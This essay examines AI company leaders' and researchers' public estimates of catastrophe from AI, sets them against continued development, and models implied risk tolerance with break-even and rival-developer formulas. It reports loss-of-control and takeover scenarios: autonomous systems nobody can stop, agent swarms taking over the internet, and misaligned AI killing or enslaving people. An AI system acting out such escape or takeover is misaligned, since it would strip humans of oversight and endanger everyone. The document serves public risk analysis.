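# What AI leaders' stated odds of catastrophe and continued development imply about their tolerance for risk

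## What AI leaders have said about the odds while building the technology

Several of the people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, and some have estimated the chance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put it as high as 25%, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as high as 20%. Senior researchers at these companies give similar and sometimes much higher figures. The companies meanwhile keep training more powerful systems. Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* put Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $1 trillion, at about the time investors were buying the company's first public shares.

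Someone who puts a project's chance of disaster at one in five and continues with it seems to be accepting that risk. But this inference depends on how reliable the stated odds are, and they are less precise than headlines suggest.

A person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is usually called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People differ on what counts as such a catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, counts only human extinction. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, also count permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but never again controls its own future. Journalists use "doom" even more loosely. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, it covers everything from people weaponizing AI to systems that escape human control. Researchers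 at Simon Fraser University, in *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, warn that the estimates in their chart differ in definitions, time horizons and conditions, and that comparing them directly needs caution.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta compete to do this. Most of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and whether anyone will know how to align it. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the aims its developers intend.

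### The heads of the companies

Amodei's figures are the most quoted, so it matters what he was asked. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports his exchange with the journalist Jeremy Kahn at a conference in Utah in July 2023. When Kahn asked about existential risk, Amodei described a progression from bias and misinformation now, to people doing "very bad things" with models that are good at biology and engineering, and later to systems so autonomous that nobody can easily stop them, with existential risk at the far end. Kahn then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

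Amodei's "this" is vague, but after that progression it most naturally covers both misuse by people and loss of control over the systems. He did not give separate odds for the two.

By 2025, reports put the odds at 10–25%, but they differed on which outcome those odds described. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column about the possibility that the pessimists are right, presents the range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) gives the same range for "civilizational catastrophe". These outcomes differ because many people could survive the collapse of a civilization.

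The 25% comes from an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, where Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The phrase "destroys humanity" in that article is Axios' explanation of p(doom), and Amodei himself named no specific outcome. Because his two numbers add up to 100%, the 25% taken literally covers everything short of a very good outcome, though an answer given on a stage may not have been meant that precisely.

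Axios' account does not break down which outcomes Amodei includes in his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He had already told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but whether he counts mass unemployment is a guess. There is better evidence that he counts misuse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that collects what AI companies say about extreme risks, quotes Amodei in 2025 describing misuse and AI autonomy as possible "threats to the lives of millions of people" and as Anthropic's main worry. Millions of deaths would be a catastrophe but still fall far short of extinction, so people who cite the 25% as an extinction estimate are adding something Amodei did not say.

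Amodei's tone sharpened in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January on a 38-page essay in which he warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless governments and companies act fast. On September 12 he published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argues that capabilities are outrunning safety work. As Cochrane (2026) summarizes it in *They're Building Skynet!! #1879*, Amodei thinks that without a slowdown, AI could be leading a swarm of agents able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’*, that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk", so in his view the probability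 depends partly on how fast the industry moves. According to the same article, Anthropic warns investors of catastrophic or existential risks in the filing for its stock market listing, though such filings don't assign likelihoods to the risks they list.

Musk has voiced concern about AI publicly for longer than anyone else on the list. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. In September 2023 he told US senators that there was some chance, "above zero", that AI will kill us all. At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". Only the 2023 remark is about everyone dying, and it includes no percentage. Later articles combine the 2023 and 2024 remarks and report a chance of up to 20% that AI destroys humanity, which may well be what he meant. In July 2025, after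 xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be. Axios quotes him as saying that if it wasn't going to be good, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked about the danger of AI without putting a number on it. He once said that AI will probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Shin (2023) judged that remark to be at least partly a joke, and the Future of Life Institute dates a version of it to 2015. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out" for humanity. By 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". On July 30, 2026, a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI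 wipes out humanity. He called the odds "very low" and refused to give a figure or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

Six weeks later, Altman said that no gamble with humanity is OK, according to Shontell (2026) in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. He called "a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade" unacceptable, as quoted in Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026). He did not endorse the estimate, and said that he did not know how anyone could make one and that the duty was the same "whether it's 10 or eight or six", according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he denied OpenAI had ever taken such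 a risk. In the same interview, he said that no lab has solved alignment and that he does not favor halting the development of more capable systems.

Altman has kept to roughly this position since. In October he argued that the world must put up with some "bad things" people do with AI, but not with "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). On a podcast covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he named two ways AI could go badly wrong, both of which everyone could survive: humanity cedes control of the future to AI systems and cannot get it back, or one person, company or country becomes far too powerful.

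Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has compared AI to nuclear energy, said it "could also be terribly destructive", and asked the world to take its risks as seriously as climate change. The Future of Life Institute's collection of his statements contains no percentage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios reports an argument that reconciles these two claims, which is that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. Pichai's "pretty high" therefore describes the danger before people respond to it. In Paris the same year, he said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

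Many of these people have also signed one sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute lists the signatories by company:

- Anthropic: Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah
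- OpenAI: Altman, the board member Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba
- Google DeepMind: Hassabis, the co-founder Shane Legg and the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim
- xAI: the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk

Unlike most of the interview remarks, the statement explicitly mentions extinction. It gives no probability or date, so a signatory could think the chance is 1% or 50%. But because they signed it, Altman and Hassabis cannot say that they regard extinction as too far-fetched to plan for.

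The pattern extends beyond the United States. In October 2025, Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### The resignation of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, these numbers circulated mostly among people who follow AI closely. Then, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. He also accused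 both companies of "gambling with our lives", which is a moral charge rather than an estimate. The post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios.

Coxon gave a deadline but no percentage. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the odds at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. International Business Times reports that he also said present chatbots carry a low extinction risk. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

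Hubinger's statement is the most usable from anyone inside a frontier developer because he names an outcome (everyone dies), a period (ten years) and a mechanism. People got it wrong almost at once. Shendruk restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, combining Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number. Altman's "10% by the end of the decade" combines them the same way. The change of deadline matters because 10% in about four years is a much higher yearly risk than 10% in ten.

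A third Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, leads work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that is right, chief executives are more worried than their mild phrasing suggests. This is one insider's impression, not based on a count, but it agrees with what Coxon said about executives in private.

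On September 11, Joe Benton, a member of one of Anthropic's safety teams, also quit. Cochrane reports that he wrote that many safety researchers see their employers as trapped in a race toward superintelligence. Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier came out the next day. Altman publicly agreed with it, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Cochrane says Hassabis gave the idea qualified support, but none of these leaders is reported to have revised his estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

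### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, is the clearest case of someone whose estimates can be followed over time. In 2023, after leaving OpenAI, he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that ends with many or most humans dead (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). In September 2026, in the week of the Coxon affair, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. That month, he estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The magazine notes that he regards his estimates as subjective.

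In November, at a lecture series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts, he gave odds that sounded far worse. He said the odds of an AI takeover are "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI keeps members of his audience from living normally, "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why someone who believes this sits on OpenAI's board.

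Christiano's estimate of one-year risk probably did not simply rise from 4% to 20% in two months, because the figures describe different outcomes. "Catastrophic loss of control" is narrower than anything that stops a person from going about life normally. His roughly even odds assume the fastest possible path, which he was arguing against. He may also have become more worried, but readers cannot tell from the wording how much of the increase reflects that.

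Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, published video interviews that autumn with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at no less than 10%, which he calls absurdly high. Nanda says he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

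These interviews show that some senior people hold such beliefs, but they are weak evidence of how common those beliefs are. Palisade acknowledges that it found its subjects through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12 when SMARTmania wrote about the project.

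Some people who give odds of catastrophe are not building AI at a frontier developer, so they have no development work to compare with their stated odds. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023. Axios gives his estimate of extinction as 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He has never claimed to have calculated these odds. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes his caveat that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and on CNN he called such figures a "wild guess". In November he told Channel 4 News only that there was a "significant chance".

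Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and signed the 2023 statement, prefers to describe the current path as "playing Russian roulette with humanity" rather than give a percentage. The tabloid RadarOnline reported in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years.

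### The estimates side by side

| Speaker and role | Date | Claim | Outcome meant | Period and conditions | Still building? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, head of Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None given | Yes | Oreskovic |
| Amodei | By 2025 | 10–25% | Extinction or civilizational catastrophe, depending on the report | None given | Yes | Axios, International Business Times |
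| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Yes | Axios |
| Musk, head of xAI | September 2023 | "above zero" | AI kills everyone | None given | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| Altman, head of OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Yes | TMZ |
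| Pichai, head of Google | 2025 | "actually pretty high" | p(doom) scenarios | Before humanity rallies | Yes | Axios |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | All humans die | Ten years | Yes | Axios |
| Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | 10–20% | Takeover, many or most humans dead | None given | No, at the time | Bove |
| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | Board member | Inc. Russia |
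| Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | If developers take the fastest path | Board member | Wilkins |
| Christiano | November 2026 | "maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral harm | One year | Board member | Wilkins |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None given | Yes | SMARTmania |
| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None given | No | SMARTmania |
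| Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | No | RadarOnline |
| Hinton, formerly Google | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | All humans die | Ten years | No | International Business Times |

No entry in the table for the head of a frontier developer includes a percentage, a date and extinction together. The entry for Hubinger, an employee, includes all three. The contrast between words and conduct is therefore clearer for senior researchers who stay in their jobs than for chief executives, whose decisions matter more.

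More importantly, Amodei and Musk did not say whether their estimates assume that their own companies keep developing AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% when xAI keeps building, it might be 19%, 20% or 22% if xAI closes, and we can't tell which from Musk's statements.

### Leaders who see little danger

Some people who build AI think the talk of extinction is wrong. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "complete B.S." in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. He argued that worry about superintelligence could wait until someone had at least a rough idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat. Someone who believes that and builds AI is acting consistently. Critics have to dispute the belief itself, because such a person hasn't knowingly accepted a risk of extinction.

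Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is a less clear case. In a 2024 interview he classed AI deception among "longer-term theoretical risks", and Mint reports that in September 2026 he and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, pushed back against calls for a slowdown. But the Future of Life Institute also quotes him as saying that he stays up at night over "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" and that the concern about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense". His views on machine takeover are consistent with continuing to build AI, though his concerns about misuse might conflict with it slightly if he ever put a number on them.

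## How a tolerance for risk is inferred from conduct

Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic keeps training models. Inferring from those two facts how much risk he accepts requires a method. Engineers and psychologists developed two in the 1960s and 1970s, during debates over nuclear power, pesticides and cars. The first is to look at the risks people already run, which gives their implied tolerance, the level of risk they seem to accept judging by what they do. The second is to ask people what level of risk is acceptable, which gives their stated tolerance.

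### Reading acceptable risk off behavior

Economists have long inferred what shoppers want from what they buy, a method called revealed preference. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied it to danger in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969). According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr assumed that society had already reached, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. If that is true, accident statistics show what risks people find acceptable, and planners can use them to judge new technologies. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a criterion for nuclear plants.

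He compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and he plotted the death rates of several common activities against estimates of what each activity was worth. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the three results that other writers kept citing:

- People accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than the involuntary risks they accept.
- The acceptable risk grows with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous.
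- People seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen then fitted curves to Starr's data and found that most of his simple numerical relationships did not hold. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplies the risk by about three and a half. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. Without that point, the curve depends on cars, airliners and electric power, and the best fit is a power of about six, so doubling the benefit multiplies the risk by about 64. The two fitted curves also cross, so it is hard to see how a fixed ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks could hold.

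The mining data had a different problem, because Starr treated a miner's whole wage as compensation for danger, when a miner in a perfectly safe pit would still expect to be paid. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the ordinary work, the cubic relationship became roughly a straight line. Starr's estimates of benefit also depended on the method used. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gives about $100. Starr had attached caveats to all this, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who treated his curves as laws of human behavior.

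Several of their objections are to the inference itself, so better data would not have fixed the method. Attitudes change, so past choices may be a poor guide to future ones. Accident records reflect the actual risks, but people choose according to the risks they perceive, often with bad information. People also take risks for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as prestige. The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a related point with a story about a Martian riding a bus in Washington. The Martian might guess from the huge red safety signs that the locals fear traffic accidents more than anything, yet the same people don't bother with seat belts in their own cars.

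These objections apply to AI leaders too, though some apply differently. Starr knew the death rates and had to guess what people believed about them, whereas AI leaders have said what they believe but nobody knows the actual risk. Starr's premise that society finds the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error has no counterpart with AI, because an error could mean extinction. A miner who takes a dangerous job for better pay is risking his own life, but the head of an AI company is also choosing for everyone else, so his conduct is at most evidence of how much risk he is willing to impose.

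### Asking people what they would accept

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions and asked people directly. For "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and had them judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society and others rated its risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scaling the rest against it. Then everyone said whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it was, or could be riskier, and by what factor. The instructions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reproduce in their repeat of the study, *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), described the task as "difficult, if not impossible" but compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power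 or highway safety.

Dividing an item's perceived risk by how many times safer participants want it to be gives an acceptable level of risk. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's version, participants who judged risks scored motor vehicles at 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, which makes the acceptable level 6.3.

In 1978, half of the judgments were that an item should be safer, 40% were that its risk was about right, and 10% were that it could be riskier. These results count against Starr's premise that society has found the best balance between risk and benefit, since most people would probably be content with such a balance. Slovic and colleagues take the judgments as a sign that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced the two.

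The study did support one of Starr's ideas, that people accept more risk from more beneficial activities. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit was 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so differences in benefit account for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk. Voluntariness was only one of several factors. People also cared about whether a risk was familiar and controllable, whether it could kill many at once, how fairly it was spread, and how well anyone understood it.

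Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version online in 2013 and analyzed answers from 75 Americans. Participants ranked the items by risk and by benefit in nearly the same order as in 1978, but called only 26% of them too risky. The link between benefit and acceptable risk disappeared, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.19, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average found the current level of risk from them about acceptable. Part of the explanation may be that many of these activities had become safer since the 1970s. With only 30 items, correlations of this size are weak evidence for or against a link.

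Evidence is mixed on whether people judge technologies by trading risk against benefit. Doing so is still a common standard for how a careful person ought to decide, and most arguments about AI leaders assume that standard. Those arguments also mix two methods, because they take the probability of catastrophe from what leaders say and infer their tolerance for risk from what they do.

### The break-even probability

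Suppose that one person decides whether anyone builds advanced AI. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if she builds it, G the gain if things go well, and L the loss if they don't. She measures both against a world in which nobody builds it, so not building is worth zero. Building has an expected value of

(1 − p)G − pL

and this is above zero when

p < G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gains from building equal the expected losses. It is 50% if G equals L and 5% if G is a nineteenth of L.

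By the same inequality, someone who builds at a given p must value the gain at no less than p/(1 − p) times the loss. At 10% that is a ninth of the loss, at 25% a third, and at 50% all of it. If catastrophe means the death of all 8.3 billion people, someone who builds at 25% must think success is worth at least as much as 2.8 billion lives. Estimates of the gain and the loss vary enormously, partly because people disagree about whether to count future generations.

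A decision to build gives only a lower bound on a person's break-even probability. Someone who builds while putting the odds of catastrophe at 25% might have a break-even probability of 26% or 90%, and would make the same decision either way. The formula also assumes that the person cares only about expected value. Someone who refuses on principle to gamble with human survival has no break-even probability, however large the gain.

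"Build or never build" is also an odd pair of options, because a sole decider could wait. Say that two more years of safety work would cut the risk from 25% to 15%, and that the delay has some cost D, which would include the people who die of diseases that AI might have cured. Waiting is then better whenever

0.10 × (G + L) > D.

If the gain is a third of the loss, so that building at 25% just breaks even, a ten-point drop in risk is worth about 1.1 billion lives. Going ahead now would be justified only if the losses from delay were greater than that. The ten-point drop is illustrative, but Amodei has written that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". Building now could pass the break-even test comfortably and still be worse than waiting.

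### Adding rivals

But Amodei is not the only one deciding. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals could carry on. Suppose they would deliver the same gain G without Anthropic, and let q be the probability of catastrophe if Anthropic stops. Building also brings the developer a private prize V, which includes profit, fame and influence. For simplicity, assume the developer gets V whether or not catastrophe follows.

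The value of building is now (1 − p)G − pL + V, and the value of stopping is (1 − q)G − qL. Subtracting one from the other, the developer builds if

p − q < V/(G + L).

The total risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe if a developer keeps building, and q is the probability if that developer stops. The difference, p − q, is the added risk. Only the added risk affects the decision, so a developer could put the total risk at 5% or 60% and make the same choice for the same reasons.

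Suppose a developer believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if it builds (p) and 26% if it does not (q), perhaps because it is more careful than the rivals who would replace it. By its own estimates, building lowers the risk by one percentage point, so it would build even with no private prize. Its leaders might still think that AI is a terrible gamble. With a break-even probability of 5%, they would never build at 25% if no one else would, but they would build here.

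If p stays at 25% and q falls to 24%, the developer adds one percentage point of risk, or about 83 million expected deaths if catastrophe means extinction. Since rivals would deliver the gain anyway, the developer's only benefit from continuing is the private prize, which has to be worth more than 1% of G + L. If the gain is a third of the loss, this threshold is equivalent to about 111 million lives. It is higher than 83 million because the extra risk also endangers the gain.

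It's hard to imagine a prize that large for anyone who values strangers' lives as much as their own. But G and L are the gain and loss as the decider counts them, so L is much smaller for someone who gives strangers little weight. Curiosity can also count toward G, and Musk's wish to be alive to see even a bad outcome might be an example.

These two developers would quote the same p(doom) and act the same way, yet one accepts no added risk and the other accepts 83 million expected deaths. They differ by two percentage points in a counterfactual that nobody can measure. Reports of Amodei's own estimate run from 10% to 25%, so the uncertainty in p alone is far larger than that difference. Whether q equals or exceeds p is one of the main disputes about AI companies.

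The formula omits the possibility that rivals would deliver the gain later or in a worse form, which would count in favor of building. The risks that individual companies add also don't sum to the total risk. Each company might be right that stopping alone would change nothing, even though the risk would fall a great deal if they all stopped.

### One choice, many explanations

Four imaginary decision-makers all publicly put the odds of catastrophe at 25%, and all build AI. Those with a q of zero believe that nobody else would build it if they stopped, so stopping would also lose the gain.

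| Decider | Believed p | Believed q | What the decider values | Added risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a huge gain | 25% | 0% | A gain worth half the loss | 25 points |
| Expects rivals to be more dangerous | 25% | 26% | A gain worth a nineteenth of the loss, no private prize | None |
| Wants the private prize | 25% | 24% | A prize worth over 1% of the gain and loss combined | 1 point |
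| Exaggerates in public | 2% | 0% | A gain worth a nineteenth of the loss | 2 points |

The decider who exaggerates is one example of how hard it is to separate beliefs from values. A high p with a large gain can lead to the same choice as a low p with a small gain, so an observer can't tell from the choice alone which pair the person has in mind. In an experiment, a researcher could get around this by offering someone many bets and changing the odds and the prizes one at a time. That doesn't work for extinction, because no one would survive to be paid for betting that it would happen.

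Inferring a person's tolerance for risk from their conduct requires knowing the odds they act on. If they don't act on their stated p(doom), a tolerance calculated from it will be wrong. One can also infer beliefs from conduct and stated values. If Altman really rejects any gamble with humanity, and OpenAI keeps building, then he must think that OpenAI adds practically no risk, as his denials suggest. If his private odds are closer to those of the more worried researchers, and he thinks OpenAI's work contributes to the danger, the same conduct implies a tolerance well above the one he states.

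To put a number on any leader's tolerance, an observer would need to know quite a lot:

- which outcomes the stated odds cover, since losing millions of people and losing everyone are very different values of L
- whether the leader acts on those odds or on other ones
- what odds the leader would give if the company stopped
- how large the leader thinks the gain is, and how much of it would arrive anyway
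- what the leader personally gets from building
- which alternatives were realistic, such as closing, pausing for a year or slowing down together with rivals
- whether the leader weighs outcomes by expected value or treats some losses as off limits
- how much of the decision belongs to the leader, as opposed to the board and investors

The public record has only fragments of what the chief executives think stopping development would achieve. Amodei's view that more time would reduce the risk is useful evidence, but it mostly concerns the pace of the whole industry. He could hold that view and still think that Anthropic would achieve nothing by stopping alone.

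### The risk of a single training run or release

Even if a leader answered all of those questions, their p(doom) usually wouldn't measure the risk of any one decision their company makes. A company decides whether to start a particular training run or release a particular model, while a p(doom) with no time limit covers every system that anyone ever builds.

If a 25% lifetime risk were spread evenly over 100 major training runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.29%, because 0.9971 multiplied by itself 100 times is roughly 0.75. That is much smaller than 25%, but if catastrophe means extinction, it still amounts to about 24 million expected deaths per run, a very large number for a business decision.

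The risk is probably not spread evenly across training runs. If Hubinger is right to worry about superintelligence rather than present chatbots, most of the danger comes from a few future runs, and someone could give a high p(doom) and still rightly consider this year's release nearly harmless. But even a harmless model can bring the dangerous ones closer by raising money for them or pushing rivals to hurry, an effect that is missed by counting only the harm the model itself could do.

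Estimates for a fixed period are easier to connect to decisions. Hubinger's figure of over 10% in ten years is at least about 1% a year if the risk is constant, and Christiano's 4% for catastrophic loss of control within one year covers a period that companies plan for. Both figures are closer to the risk of a particular training run than a lifetime p(doom) is, though neither measures that risk directly.

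Small risks can also add up to one that a company's leaders would have rejected as a single decision. A company willing to take a 1% risk on each run would approve all 100 runs in the example, even though together they carry a 25% chance of catastrophe. Its leaders might also plan to stop before the most dangerous runs, and their willingness to do the current one is little evidence of whether they have such a plan.

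## The view that continued building gambles with other people's lives

Many critics care less about the exact level of risk that AI leaders would accept than about whose lives they are risking. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. His complaint is that AI companies are risking everyone's lives, whereas people who play Russian roulette risk their own. Yoshua Bengio uses the same image. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI turns out catastrophic,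 which is close to the 17% chance of being shot by a revolver with one bullet in six chambers.

Coxon, an Anthropic insider, made the same complaint when he spoke of "gambling with our lives." He called the company's strategy a "hubristic gamble" and said that a company's internal chat was no place to decide on it, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He objects to the strategy itself and doesn't claim to have caught Anthropic breaking its own rules. He had been there for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

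The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) develops this charge at length in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift and asks the passenger whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which had not been released when he wrote in August 2025. He notes three differences: nobody has reliable odds for an AI model, the stakes are vastly larger, and, unlike Altman, the taxi driver asked first. He thinks all three oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver.

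The possible benefits are larger as well as the possible harms, because a useful AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes. GPT-5's release without a catastrophe is weak evidence against Häggström's argument, since a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster goes well 99 times in 100.

The critics' case has four premises and a conclusion:

- The people building advanced AI believe that it carries a large risk of catastrophe.
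- No other industry may impose such a risk on the public.
- The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it.
- The builders collect a private reward, while nearly all of the loss would fall on others.
- So the builders should stop.

### Whether the builders believe the risk is large

This premise fits Anthropic best. Hubinger and Marks still work there, and both said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found such replies more shocking than Coxon's resignation. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building.

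This view fits OpenAI less well. Altman calls the odds of extinction "very low", and Coxon himself said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). When Russell was due to testify in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company asked the court to exclude him, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist" (The Decoder, *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*). Lawyers write motions to win, so this motion is poor evidence of what OpenAI's executives privately think.

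Executives who, like LeCun, really think the risk is tiny are not knowingly gambling. Critics could still accuse them of negligence, because the warnings are hard to miss. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. But negligence is a different charge, and critics would have to show that a careful person would have seen a large risk.

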